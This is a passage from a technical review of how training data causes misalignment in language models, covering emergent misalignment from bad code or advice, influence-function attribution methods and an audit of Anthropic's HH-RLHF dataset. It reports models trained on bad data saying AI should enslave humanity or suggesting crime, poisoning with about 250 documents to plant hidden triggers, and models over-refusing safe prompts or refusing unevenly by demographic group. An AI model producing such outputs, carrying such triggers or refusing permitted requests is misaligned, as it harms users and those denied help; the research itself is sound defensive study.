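Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it sometimes answered that AI should enslave humanity.

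Training on bad advice has the same effect as training on bad code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, careers and car maintenance. Each question came with a correct answer, a subtly wrong one and an obviously wrong one. Training on wrong answers from any of the fields made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but training on the correct answers did not. After training on wrong advice about cars, the model was asked for quick ways to make money and suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

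Wang and colleagues traced the change to a few features inside the model. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's internal states and looked for features that became more active after training on wrong answers. The most important one responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. They explain this by saying that adopting such a character makes all the bad answers in the dataset more probable at once, so training amplifies the character and everything else it would say. In terms of gradients, thousands of otherwise different examples share a component that strengthens the character, and only this shared component adds up across them.

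The characters seem to come from pretraining text. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and searched a million web documents for text associated with them. The search returned recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

### How an influence function scores an example

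In September 2026, researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, asked whether all the examples in such a dataset contribute equally (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*). They used three of the sets from Wang and colleagues, with 6,000 examples each of wrong advice on cars, careers and education. They trained on 5,900 examples from a set and kept 100 for evaluation. Most of their experiments used the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model as it stood after SFT but before preference training. To measure misalignment, they collected ten answers to each of 44 questions and had another language model, Qwen 3 32B, score them from 0 (totally misaligned) to 9 (totally aligned). Answers that scored below 3 counted as misaligned. Before the model was trained on bad advice, Qwen rated more than 95% of its answers as aligned.

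An influence function estimates what each example contributes without retraining the model. Let $\phi$ be a number that measures the behaviour of interest, $\theta^*$ the trained model's parameters, and $w_m$ a small extra weight on training example $z_m$. The influence of the example is

$$\frac{d\phi}{dw_m} = -\nabla_\theta \phi(\theta^*)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta^*, z_m).$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The vector $\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta^*, z_m)$ is the gradient of the loss on the example. With the minus sign, it is the direction in which extra weight on the example would push the parameters.

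$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. It describes how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move away from $\theta^*$. Its inverse converts the push into a movement. The same push moves the parameters less in directions where the loss curves sharply, because moving that way raises the loss on the other training examples more. If the curvature is 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the same push moves the parameters 20 times as far in the second.

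Finally, $\nabla_\theta \phi(\theta^*)$ describes how the behaviour changes when the parameters move. Multiplying it by the movement gives the predicted change in the behaviour.

The behaviour is hard to write as a formula, because misalignment can take the form of many different answers. Paulo and colleagues define it through judged completions. For each question $x_q$, they sample ten answers $y_{q,i}$ from the misaligned model, obtain their scores $s_{q,i}$ and compare each score with the average $\bar{s}_q$ for that question. With the signs arranged so that a larger $\phi$ means more misalignment, the gradient is

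$$\nabla_\theta \phi = \sum_{q}\sum_{i} (\bar{s}_q - s_{q,i})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{q,i} \mid x_q).$$

If five answers score 1 and the other five score 7, the average is 4. The bad answers get a weight of +3 and the good ones −3. Whatever all ten have in common, such as being in English or offering advice, mostly cancels out. A training example scores highly if fitting it would make the bad answers more probable relative to the good ones. A question whose ten answers all receive the same score adds nothing.

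The researchers therefore used the same 44 questions to compute the scores and to test them, which could make the scores look better than they are. To check this, they computed the influence from only 22 of the questions and tested on all 44, and the results were very similar.

### Two ways to avoid the full Hessian

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its part of the Hessian has about 280 trillion entries. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes the calculation feasible by treating each layer separately and approximating its curvature with two matrices, which for this layer have about 17 million entries each. One matrix records how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other records how the gradients at its outputs vary together. The eigenvalue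 correction then adjusts the strength of the curvature along the directions these matrices define.

A cheaper method leaves out the Hessian altogether. It goes back to TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, based on what happens in a single training step. A step on example $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla_\theta\ell(z)$, so the loss on a test example changes by approximately

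$$-\eta\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}\nabla_\theta \ell(z).$$

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the step reduces the test loss if the product of the two gradients is positive and increases it if the product is negative. TracIn adds up these products over versions of the model saved at different points in training. Paulo and colleagues use only the final version, and they replace the product with the cosine of the angle between the gradients so that an example can't score highly just because its gradient is large. They computed both kinds of score with Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues' *Bergson* (2026), an open-source library. EK-FAC was only slightly better than the cosine.

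Both methods are approximations. The influence formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which one pass over 5,900 examples does not guarantee. The researchers therefore tested the scores by removing examples and retraining, with 12 training runs for each filtering experiment.

### Why single scores do not add up to a group's effect

An auditor usually wants to know how much a whole group of examples contributes. Adding up the examples' individual scores can give a badly wrong estimate when the examples are similar, as they are in minority modes. For example, removing one of the 5,200 flattery pairs hardly changes the model, because the other 5,199 train the same behavior, so each pair may have a low score. Removing all 5,200 could still change the model considerably.

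For linear regression, the error has an exact formula. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, compared the effect of removing $c$ identical copies of an example, $A_c$, with the effect of removing one copy, $A_1$:

$$\frac{A_c}{A_1} = \frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}.$$

Here $h$ is the leverage of a single copy, a measure of how strongly it can pull the fitted line towards itself. With 100 copies and $h = 0.005$, removing all of them has 199 times the effect of removing one, about twice the sum of their individual effects. With $h = 0.009$, it has 991 times the effect. But if two examples pull the model in opposing directions, removing both may change it less than removing one.

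In practice, summed scores have sometimes worked well. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) tested them on 1,700 groups in each of five datasets. The groups ranged from 0.25% to 25% of the examples, and most were deliberately coherent. The summed scores put the groups in nearly the right order (rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99) but usually underestimated the size of the effect. The models were all forms of logistic regression, which is much simpler than a language model. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) reports that underestimation is a particular problem when a model has at least roughly as many parameters as training examples.

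Researchers have tried to correct the sum since at least 2019, when Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, added a second-order term that improved the estimates for linear models. A newer correction comes from Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*. They estimate the change in a test loss $f$ after removing a group $S$ from $N$ examples as

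$$\frac{1}{N}\nabla f^{\top} u_S + \frac{1}{2N^2}\, u_S^{\top} H_f\, u_S, \qquad u_S = \sum_{i \in S} H^{-1}\nabla \ell(z_i),$$

where $H_f$ is the Hessian of the test loss. The first term is the usual sum. The second contains a contribution from every pair of examples in the group, which for the flattery pairs means 27 million contributions, and they are positive when two examples affect the test loss in the same way.

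The direction of the error therefore depends on the group. The plain sum understates the damage when removing the group makes the test loss worse, and overstates the benefit when removal improves the loss, as an auditor hopes it will when deleting a bad group. Koh and colleagues had already noticed that groups of the second kind were exceptions to the underestimation they usually found.

Heo and colleagues tested six combinations of dataset and model. For groups of similar examples, the plain sum ranged from accurate to nearly useless, while their correction gave the best ranking in all six. They also used influence to choose 5% of a pool of 270,000 instruction examples for training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The examples with the highest individual scores gave an average of 57.3 on seven tests, compared with 63.0 for a random selection and 66.9 for a selection that allowed for interactions between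 examples. High scorers tend to resemble one another, so a selection based on individual scores can include many examples that teach the same thing.

### What happened when the examples were removed

Paulo and colleagues report their main results for the career-advice dataset, where 20% is 1,180 examples. They compared influence with WildGuard, an existing classifier that estimates how harmful a response is.

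| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20%, by WildGuard | about 45% |
| Least harmful 20%, by WildGuard | about 47% |

Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. If every example contributed a fixed amount, the effect would have fallen by about a fifth, or roughly eight percentage points, so the remaining examples evidently have much the same effect as the removed ones. Removing the fifth with the highest influence scores did reduce the effect, but only by five points, so the model would still be badly misaligned. The result was similar when the researchers repeated some of the remaining data to keep the number of training steps constant.

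Training on a random 5% of the examples (295) produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full set, which shows the redundancy even more clearly. Depending on which 5% the researchers chose, the rate could be as high as 60% or as low as 20%. A single pass over 1% of the examples (59) produced little misalignment. When the researchers repeated the 59 most influential examples to match the full number of training steps, most of the misalignment returned, but the 59 least influential examples had barely any effect.

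Many low-influence examples still cause misalignment when they are the only training data. Removing them raises the misalignment rate because the stronger examples then make up more of what remains. Part of the difference also comes from how well the model learns the narrow task. A model trained on the least influential 20% gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for the full set.

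### Harmfulness is not the same as influence

WildGuard was at a disadvantage in these experiments because every example in the dataset was bad advice, so Paulo and colleagues also trained on an even mix of good and bad advice. They compared the methods by AUC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen bad example higher than a randomly chosen good one. WildGuard's AUC was 0.9998 and EK-FAC's was 0.9171.

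Even so, removing the 20% of examples with the highest EK-FAC scores left a slightly less misaligned model than removing the 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful, although WildGuard's selection contained more bad advice. Keeping only the safest 20% by either method prevented misalignment altogether. The small difference between the two removals still shows that the best detector of bad examples need not be the best guide to which ones to remove, because some bad advice does more damage than the rest and a filter that recognizes bad advice treats all of it alike.

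The damage an example does also depends on the model. In the car-advice dataset, the rankings for most pairs of models correlated at 0.3 to 0.6. For careers and education, some correlations were negative. Rankings from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering Olmo's data with scores from Qwen or Llama models still helped, though generally less than using Olmo's own scores. Models from the same family were not consistently better substitutes. A group of examples that matters for one model may therefore matter less for its successor, even with the same dataset.

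### Do the influential examples have anything in common?

Influence varies gradually across the examples in these datasets. Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples into tenths by influence and trained a separate model on each tenth. The rate of misalignment generally rose with influence across the whole range, with no obvious boundary between a small set of dangerous examples and a harmless remainder. The most influential tenth gave a rate 20 points above that of a random tenth, and the least influential gave a rate 20 points below it.

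The influential examples also don't have to form a cluster. An influence score measures how far an example pushes the model towards misaligned answers. Two examples can have the same score and differ in every other respect, including their subject, wording and position in an embedding. The top 5% may have a consistent effect on the model without forming a minority mode that an analyst could find by grouping similar texts.

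The 20 career examples printed in the paper, ten from each end of the EK-FAC ranking, suggest that tone matters more than topic. In both lists, most of the users want to change jobs or learn a skill, and some answers advise skipping formal education. But the most influential answers are absurd and stated with complete certainty. One tells a mobile developer to wait for an invitation to lead research at NASA, and another tells someone returning to work to claim to have been an undercover agent. Six of the ten tell the user to do something "solely", "only" or "exclusively", while none of the ten least influential answers does. Those answers are milder. For example, one recommends an introductory course to an engineer who asked for an advanced one.

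Twenty examples are too few to establish a theme, but a larger comparison gave a similar result. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, overconfidence and the vulnerability of the user. Wrongness and overconfidence were moderately correlated with influence, but selecting examples by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting them by influence. They say they have no convincing explanation for what makes an example influential.

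Some evidence also suggests that blatant errors are not the most damaging. Wang and colleagues found slightly more misalignment in models trained on subtly wrong advice than in models trained on obviously wrong advice. Their grading may account for part of this difference, because they classified absurd or satirical answers as incoherent instead of misaligned, and models trained on obvious errors gave more such answers.

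### Tracing a concept instead of an answer

Influence scores can also reflect superficial similarities between a training example and the answers used to define the behaviour. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, address this by replacing the answer with a direction $v$ in the model's internal states that represents a concept, such as "evil". If $f_v(x)$ is the strength of that concept when the model processes a test input $x$, the score of a training example $z$ is

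$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = \nabla_\theta f_v(x)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z).$$

This is the same calculation as before, apart from the sign convention, with a different quantity in place of $\phi$.

In one test, the model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Kowal and colleagues used an SAE to group the training examples by feature and summed the influence of each group. The top groups under ordinary influence functions concerned legal terms, tax relief and restaurants. Under Concept Influence, they concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, and most of their influence came from the misaligned half of the dataset. Removing whole groups in the order given by Concept Influence also changed the "evil" trait more than removing groups chosen by ordinary influence. Combining SAE groups with Concept Influence is probably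 more useful for finding minority modes than ranking single examples, because it gives each group a recognizable theme and an estimated effect.

Removing the Hessian and some of the other derivatives from the method gives roughly the "projection difference", which measures how much more of the concept the training response contains than the model's own response to the same prompt. Removing the model's own response as well gives a "vector filter", which measures only how much of the concept the training example contains. The researchers timed all four methods on 1,000 examples, not counting the time to compute the inverse Hessian.

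| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Vector filter | 57 |

At these speeds, 260,000 examples would take about three and a half days with Concept Influence and four hours with the vector filter. Concept Influence was the most reliable of the four methods on datasets that were half benign and half misaligned. The vector filter did well when the bad examples resembled the behaviour under test, but sometimes failed completely when they didn't, as with school mathematics mistakes that made a model more "evil". Probes of this kind also work on preference pairs, as with OLMo 2. Researchers have also applied attribution to the human preferences in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset.

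Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which about 2% to 3% are toxic. Training on all the English data raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. The filter worked well, but it discarded 95% of the data, so this result doesn't show that the toxic 2% to 3% caused the increase.

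### How large a mode has to be

The three datasets in the EleutherAI study consist entirely of bad advice, whereas a minority group makes up only part of a dataset, and the other examples can counteract it. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the proportion by mixing correct and incorrect answers while keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but for code, it appeared only once 75% was insecure. The toxic persona feature became more active at 5% incorrect answers (300 examples), when the misalignment score was still zero.

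Paulo and colleagues needed about the same number, 295, to misalign a model when there was no other data. The two studies used different models and judges, but the comparison suggests that the 5,700 correct answers in the same field were the important factor, because they taught the opposite lesson. A smaller share of bad advice might be enough if the rest of the data is about something else. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added bad medical advice to a general instruction dataset. With 1% bad data, honesty scores fell by 25% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8% for Llama 3.1 8B, relative to the original models. The results of their second test, which measured deception, were less clear. Llama's deception rate was lower with 5% or 20% bad data than with none, but higher with 30%.

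The number of bad examples may be a better measure than their share of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

The trigger probably helps, because no clean document contradicts what the model learns about it. Ordinary subject matter can also act as a trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which the 20% for fish contained poison and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. In another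 experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the instructions asked for the answer as Python code, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code, and some misalignment remained with 5% insecure code.

Mixing in good data can therefore confine a mode's effect to prompts that resemble the mode, rather than remove it. Later training on good data can do the same. Wang and colleagues lowered a misaligned model's score to 0.1% with 120 examples of secure code. But when Dubiński and colleagues trained their models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful conversation after the insecure code, the models still gave misaligned answers to prompts that contained cues from the code. A developer who removes or outweighs a suspected mode has to test the new model on both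 standard prompts and prompts that resemble the mode.

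## Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, usually called HH-RLHF, is a public collection of about 169,000 preference pairs for training chat assistants. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how the data was collected. About a quarter of the pairs come from conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave, and these pairs often reward the opposite of what the rest do. These conflicting groups are a by-product of how Anthropic collected the data, whereas researchers built the bad-advice datasets to have a single theme.

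### Two tasks with different instructions

Crowdworkers chatted with language models, most of which had 52 billion parameters. At each turn they picked one of two responses, and the conversation continued from the one they picked. For the helpful subset, they asked for advice or help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmless subset, they tried to provoke harmful answers, a practice called red-teaming, and picked the more harmful response. In this subset, the response labeled "chosen" is therefore the one the crowdworker didn't pick.

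| Source of the responses | Helpful pairs | Harmless pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several responses (usually 16), according to an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models already trained with RLHF | 22,000 | 0 |

Nearly all the harmless pairs come from the weakest of the three sources, so the subsets differ in response quality as well as in subjects and instructions.

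Bai and colleagues mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. When the researchers selected their regular workers, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data, so one person's habits could have created a minority group of examples. The researchers later labelled about 320 pairs themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of them.

### Why the subsets contradict each other

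Suppose a reward model scores responses only on compliance, adding $w$ points if a response complies with the request. If every helpful pair favours compliance, every harmless pair favours refusal, and 73% of the pairs are helpful, training settles at $\sigma(w) = 0.73$, or $w \approx 1$. The model then always prefers compliance, so it ranks every helpful pair correctly and every harmless pair incorrectly. To do better, it has to distinguish the two kinds of request and score them differently.

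Real reward models showed the same conflict. Models that Bai and colleagues trained on only one subset did much worse than chance on the other. Models trained on a mixture learned both rules, and the larger ones were less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture. Raising the weight of the harmless pairs from one to ten lowered accuracy on helpful pairs by 7.4% for the smallest model (13 million parameters) and by 1.5% for the largest.

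The two kinds of request differ enough that an analyst can partly find the minority from the majority alone. Bai and colleagues recorded a model's internal states for the helpful prompts and measured how far each new prompt's states were from their average, giving more weight to directions in which helpful prompts vary little. This distance separated harmless-subset prompts from helpful ones with an AUC of about 0.85, though the method used no examples of harmless-subset prompts. With ten examples, the AUC rose to 0.94. Most minority groups would be harder to find, since this one is large and its prompts stand out.

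The conflict also affected the assistants. Many early versions recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to optimizing too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A flat refusal scores well on nearly every red-teaming prompt and is easy to learn.

Models could also learn little from the data beyond refusal. Crowdworkers always continued from the more harmful response, so the conversations got worse as they went on, and the pairs contain few good answers late in a difficult conversation. The researchers reduced the problem by training on more prompts from the helpfulness data, and recommended that others ask annotators to pick the better response instead.

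### Reading the harmless pairs

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the dataset by extracting its topics, reading a sample and training models on different versions of it. They first ran the helpful and harmless subsets separately through BERTopic, a program that clusters embedded texts and lists each cluster's typical words. Topics in the helpful subset included cooking, history and holidays, while those in the harmless subset included digital piracy, relationships and alcohol. The only topic in both concerned the interaction itself, with words such as "assistant", "want" and "help".

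They then embedded the red-teaming prompts and used k-means to group them into ten clusters. Nine concern a kind of harm: theft, drugs, violence, other crimes, pranks, sexual content, invasions of privacy, racist language and other offensive language. The tenth is labelled "irrelevant". The audit doesn't report what share of the prompts each cluster contains, so it doesn't establish which clusters are minority modes. Prompts can also vary more than the cluster names suggest. The "irrelevant" cluster includes a joke about a Hispanic accent, while the paper's other examples of irrelevant prompts include a question about whether time only flows forward.

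The subsets contradict each other most directly on ordinary questions. If a crowdworker on the red-teaming task asks what someone might write in alphabet soup, the preferred answer in the pair can be the less responsive one, whereas in the helpful subset it would be the better one.

The clusters describe only what users asked, so the auditors also read the assistant's chosen responses. They developed three categories from 400 conversations and then labelled a random 10% of the harmless subset, about 4,200 conversations. The table applies their percentages to the 42,537 harmless pairs in the 160,800-pair training split.

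| Chosen response | Share of harmless subset | Estimated pairs | Share of all training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable: declines for safety reasons, or explains the harm | 11.8% | 5,000 | 3.1% |
| Unhelpful: nonsense, repetition or failure to understand | 44.5% | 18,900 | 11.8% |
| Harmful: answers the request or expresses a harmful opinion | 43.7% | 18,600 | 11.6% |

The responses that the harmless subset was meant to encourage are a minority of about 3%. Almost four times as many are harmless only because the model failed. In one harmful example, a user who says they are a detective wants to frame a homeless man for murder. Both responses go along with the plan. The chosen one suggests picking a different homeless person, and the rejected one suggests also accusing the man of an earlier killing.

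These percentages are approximate. One auditor labelled each conversation, and when the team relabelled 400 of them, Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was 0.50, which for these categories means the labels matched on roughly seven conversations in ten. The total for each category hardly changed, so the percentages are more reliable than the individual labels. The auditors also accepted the crowdworkers' view of which prompts were adversarial, so they may have counted some ordinary answers to ordinary questions as harmful.

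In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) had GPT-4o-mini judge 49,388 pairs from single-turn conversations in HH-RLHF, using a fixed policy on dangerous content, hate speech, sexual material and harassment. GPT-4o-mini rated 87.2% of the rejected responses as safe. By its ratings, at most 12.8% of the pairs can combine a safe chosen response with an unsafe rejected one, which is the contrast needed for safety training. This is partly because the harmless subset has fewer pairs than this, so some of the 49,388 must come from the helpful subset, where a rejected response is often just less useful.

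The harmful group's effect depends on the training method. A model trained with DPO can still learn something useful from two bad responses, because the rejected one is usually worse. SFT on the chosen responses ignores the rejected ones, so the model learns to imitate a harmful answer.

### What models learned to refuse

Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models with little or no previous safety training: GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. Each had one pass of SFT on the chosen responses and two passes of DPO. They used three versions of the data: the helpful subset alone, the full dataset, and the full dataset minus the 6,724 pairs (4.2%) whose prompts contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young".

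They tested the models on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. The table gives the percentage of responses they counted as refusals, first for the safe prompts and then for the unsafe ones.

| Model | Helpful subset | Full dataset | Filtered dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1 / 0.1 | 33.7 / 61.2 | 23.2 / 49.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1 / 1.4 | 16.0 / 44.2 | 17.2 / 39.3 |
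| OPT 2.7B | 0.1 / 1.0 | 26.0 / 62.5 | 21.4 / 59.3 |

The first two columns show that the harmless subset taught the models to refuse. Models trained with the harmless pairs refused 44% to 63% of unsafe prompts, while models trained without them refused almost none. The helpful subset has less data, but that can hardly explain such a large difference.

Many of these refusals expressed confusion. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also appear in answers like "I'm sorry, I don't understand the question." Pythia gave such an answer when asked how to terminate a contract. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 used the word "sorry" in 20% of its outputs, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful subset alone. The auditors think the models learned this from the large unhelpful group in the harmless subset. This is plausible because the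 wording matches, but they did not retrain the models without that group.

Refusal rates also varied with the demographic group mentioned in the question. The researchers inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 25 safe questions and collected 25 responses to each version. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the time when the question mentioned African Americans and 88% for Hispanic people, but 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". These differences broadly follow the data, where "old" and "young" are more common in helpful prompts, and "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in harmless ones. After filtering, refusal rates fell for almost all the terms.

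This supports the idea that the models had linked some groups with harmful requests, but the filter also changed other behaviour. GPT-2's refusals of unsafe prompts fell by 12 percentage points. Its refusals of safe XSTest prompts fell by 10.6 points, more than the discrimination questions about real groups could account for, since they made up only 25 of the 250 safe prompts (10%). Pythia's refusals of safe prompts rose slightly. Without a run that removed 6,724 random pairs, it is hard to say how much of the change came from the identity terms. The filter also removed friendly mentions of these groups from the helpful subset, and those mentions may have counteracted the association.

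None of the ten topic clusters had a test of this kind. The audit therefore doesn't show whether the models learned to refuse questions about theft, for example, from the theft prompts or learned a general rule from all the clusters together.

### Effects beyond refusal

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) measured five other behaviours. They trained three Pythia models, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama on about 100,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. After SFT on the chosen responses, they trained each model with either DPO or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model's scores. The percentages below are relative changes from the original models, averaged over the four models and both methods.

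| Behaviour | Test | Change | Main stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | Recognizing 983 immoral actions | Improved by 31% | SFT, then PPO or DPO |
| Stereotypical bias | Agreeing with 1,152 stereotypes | Rose by 150% | SFT |
| Truthfulness | 817 multiple-choice questions | Accuracy fell by 25% | SFT |
| Privacy leakage | 1,800 requests for private details | Rose by 12% | PPO or DPO |
| Toxicity | Completing about 1,200 provocative sentences | Negligible | None |

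A toxicity detector gave high scores to 5.7% of the chosen responses and 8.6% of the rejected ones. These rates are consistent with how the models' toxicity changed in training. It rose slightly during SFT, when the models learned to imitate the chosen responses, and fell again during preference training, when they learned to prefer those responses to the rejected ones.

The ethics and bias results may both reflect a greater tendency to answer "Yes". In the prompts printed in Li and colleagues' appendix, the model must answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether an action is morally wrong or whether the model agrees with a stereotype. All 983 actions are wrong, so a model that always answered "Yes" would get a perfect ethics score and the worst possible bias score. The share of immoral actions that models failed to recognize fell from 56.8% to about 39%, while agreement with stereotypes rose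 from below 40% to over 80%. Because the ethics test included no acceptable actions, it can't show whether the models became better at moral judgement or just more likely to answer "Yes".

Li and colleagues suggest that bias increased because the helpful subset taught models to go along with users. They explain the privacy result similarly, suggesting that the models became more willing to fulfil a recent request. Both explanations are hypotheses about a group of pairs. Training on the helpful subset alone would have tested them, as it did for refusals.

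The truthfulness result may not apply to larger models. Bai and colleagues used the same benchmark, TruthfulQA, and found that RLHF improved their large models' scores, with bigger gains at larger sizes. They also warned against drawing conclusions about large models from small ones. Li and colleagues expected their results to carry over to larger models but didn't test any above 7 billion parameters.

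### Adapting influence scores to each training stage

To find which pairs were responsible, Li and colleagues used DataInf, a fast approximation to the influence function described earlier. DataInf is more accurate for models fine-tuned with LoRA, a technique that stores the change in each weight matrix as the product of two much smaller matrices. Li and colleagues had trained all the weights, so they first approximated the changes as products of this kind, which adds another source of error.

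They also had to define the behaviour. For each test question, they formed a pair from the model's answers before and after a training stage. A training pair then gets a high score if learning from it would move the model from the old answer towards the new one. The loss in the calculation depends on the stage:

- For SFT, it is the usual loss for predicting the tokens of the chosen response.
- For PPO, it is the Bradley-Terry loss of the reward model, because the reinforcement learning step does not use the preference pairs directly. The scores therefore concern what the reward model learned, and only indirectly what the language model did.
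- For DPO, it is the DPO loss, so the scores apply to the language model itself.

If $I(z_i)$ is the influence of training pair $z_i$ on the test loss, the overall contribution score for a stage with $n$ pairs is

$$\bar{I} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{I(z_i)}{\max_j |I(z_j)|}.$$

The minus sign makes the score positive when the pairs, on average, push the model in the direction it moved. Dividing by the largest value keeps the score between −1 and 1, but makes it depend on how evenly the influence is spread. If 100,000 pairs contribute equally, the score is 1. If one of them contributes ten times as much as each of the others, the score drops to about 0.1, although the total effect has hardly changed.

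For Pythia 6.9B, bias had the highest score of the five behaviours at the SFT stage (0.064), and privacy had the highest at the DPO stage (0.124). Most of the change in bias and privacy occurred at those respective stages. Li and colleagues treat this match as support for their method, though they computed the scores from the same answers that showed the changes. Truthfulness scored only 0.021 after SFT, because a few pairs accounted for most of the effect. The score can't show whether such pairs are a minority mode or a few unrelated outliers.

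The scores do not identify any group of examples that caused a change. Li and colleagues picked out pairs they judged harmful and then checked the scores, which mostly matched their judgement. In one pair, a user asks whether blonde people are really dumb, and the chosen response begins with the claim that some stereotypes are well-founded. Li and colleagues suggest removing high-scoring pairs, but they did not retrain a model to see whether this helps. Averaging the existing scores separately for the helpful and harmless subsets would be an easy first check on their explanation of the bias result, although only retraining could confirm it.

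### How researchers use the dataset now

The results from GPT-2, Pythia and the first Llama are now mainly of historical interest as measurements of models, but the pairs haven't changed. Anthropic changed its approach within a year. *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human feedback for helpfulness but used feedback from an AI model to train harmlessness.

In 2026, researchers still use HH-RLHF to compare training methods. *PLC-DPO* (2026) tests a method for handling noisy labels on the original dataset and on HH-Golden, a version whose preferred responses are better. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) calls the dataset a "standard benchmark for alignment research". After removing long examples, it uses 35,908 harmless and 34,873 helpful training pairs. Harmless pairs are just over half of this set, compared with a quarter of the full training set.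 Two studies that report results on HH-RLHF may therefore have trained on very different mixtures of helpful and harmless pairs.

Label checkers also have trouble with the conflict between the subsets. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, the program Cleanlab flagged 38.97% of the labels as possibly wrong. Some probably are wrong, because Anthropic's researchers often disagreed with the crowdworkers. But a checker that looks for labels that break the general pattern can also flag correct labels in a group that follows a different rule.

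In the audit from *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, described earlier, repairing or removing flagged training pairs before DPO raised accuracy by 0.5% to 0.6% on held-out pairs and by 3.1% to 3.5% on test pairs with corrected labels. To avoid deleting rare prompts, the method exempts any pair that is among the 15 nearest neighbours of at most one other pair. This rule protects outliers but not minority modes, because the members of a mode are usually one another's neighbours.

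## Chatbot Arena: votes against refusals

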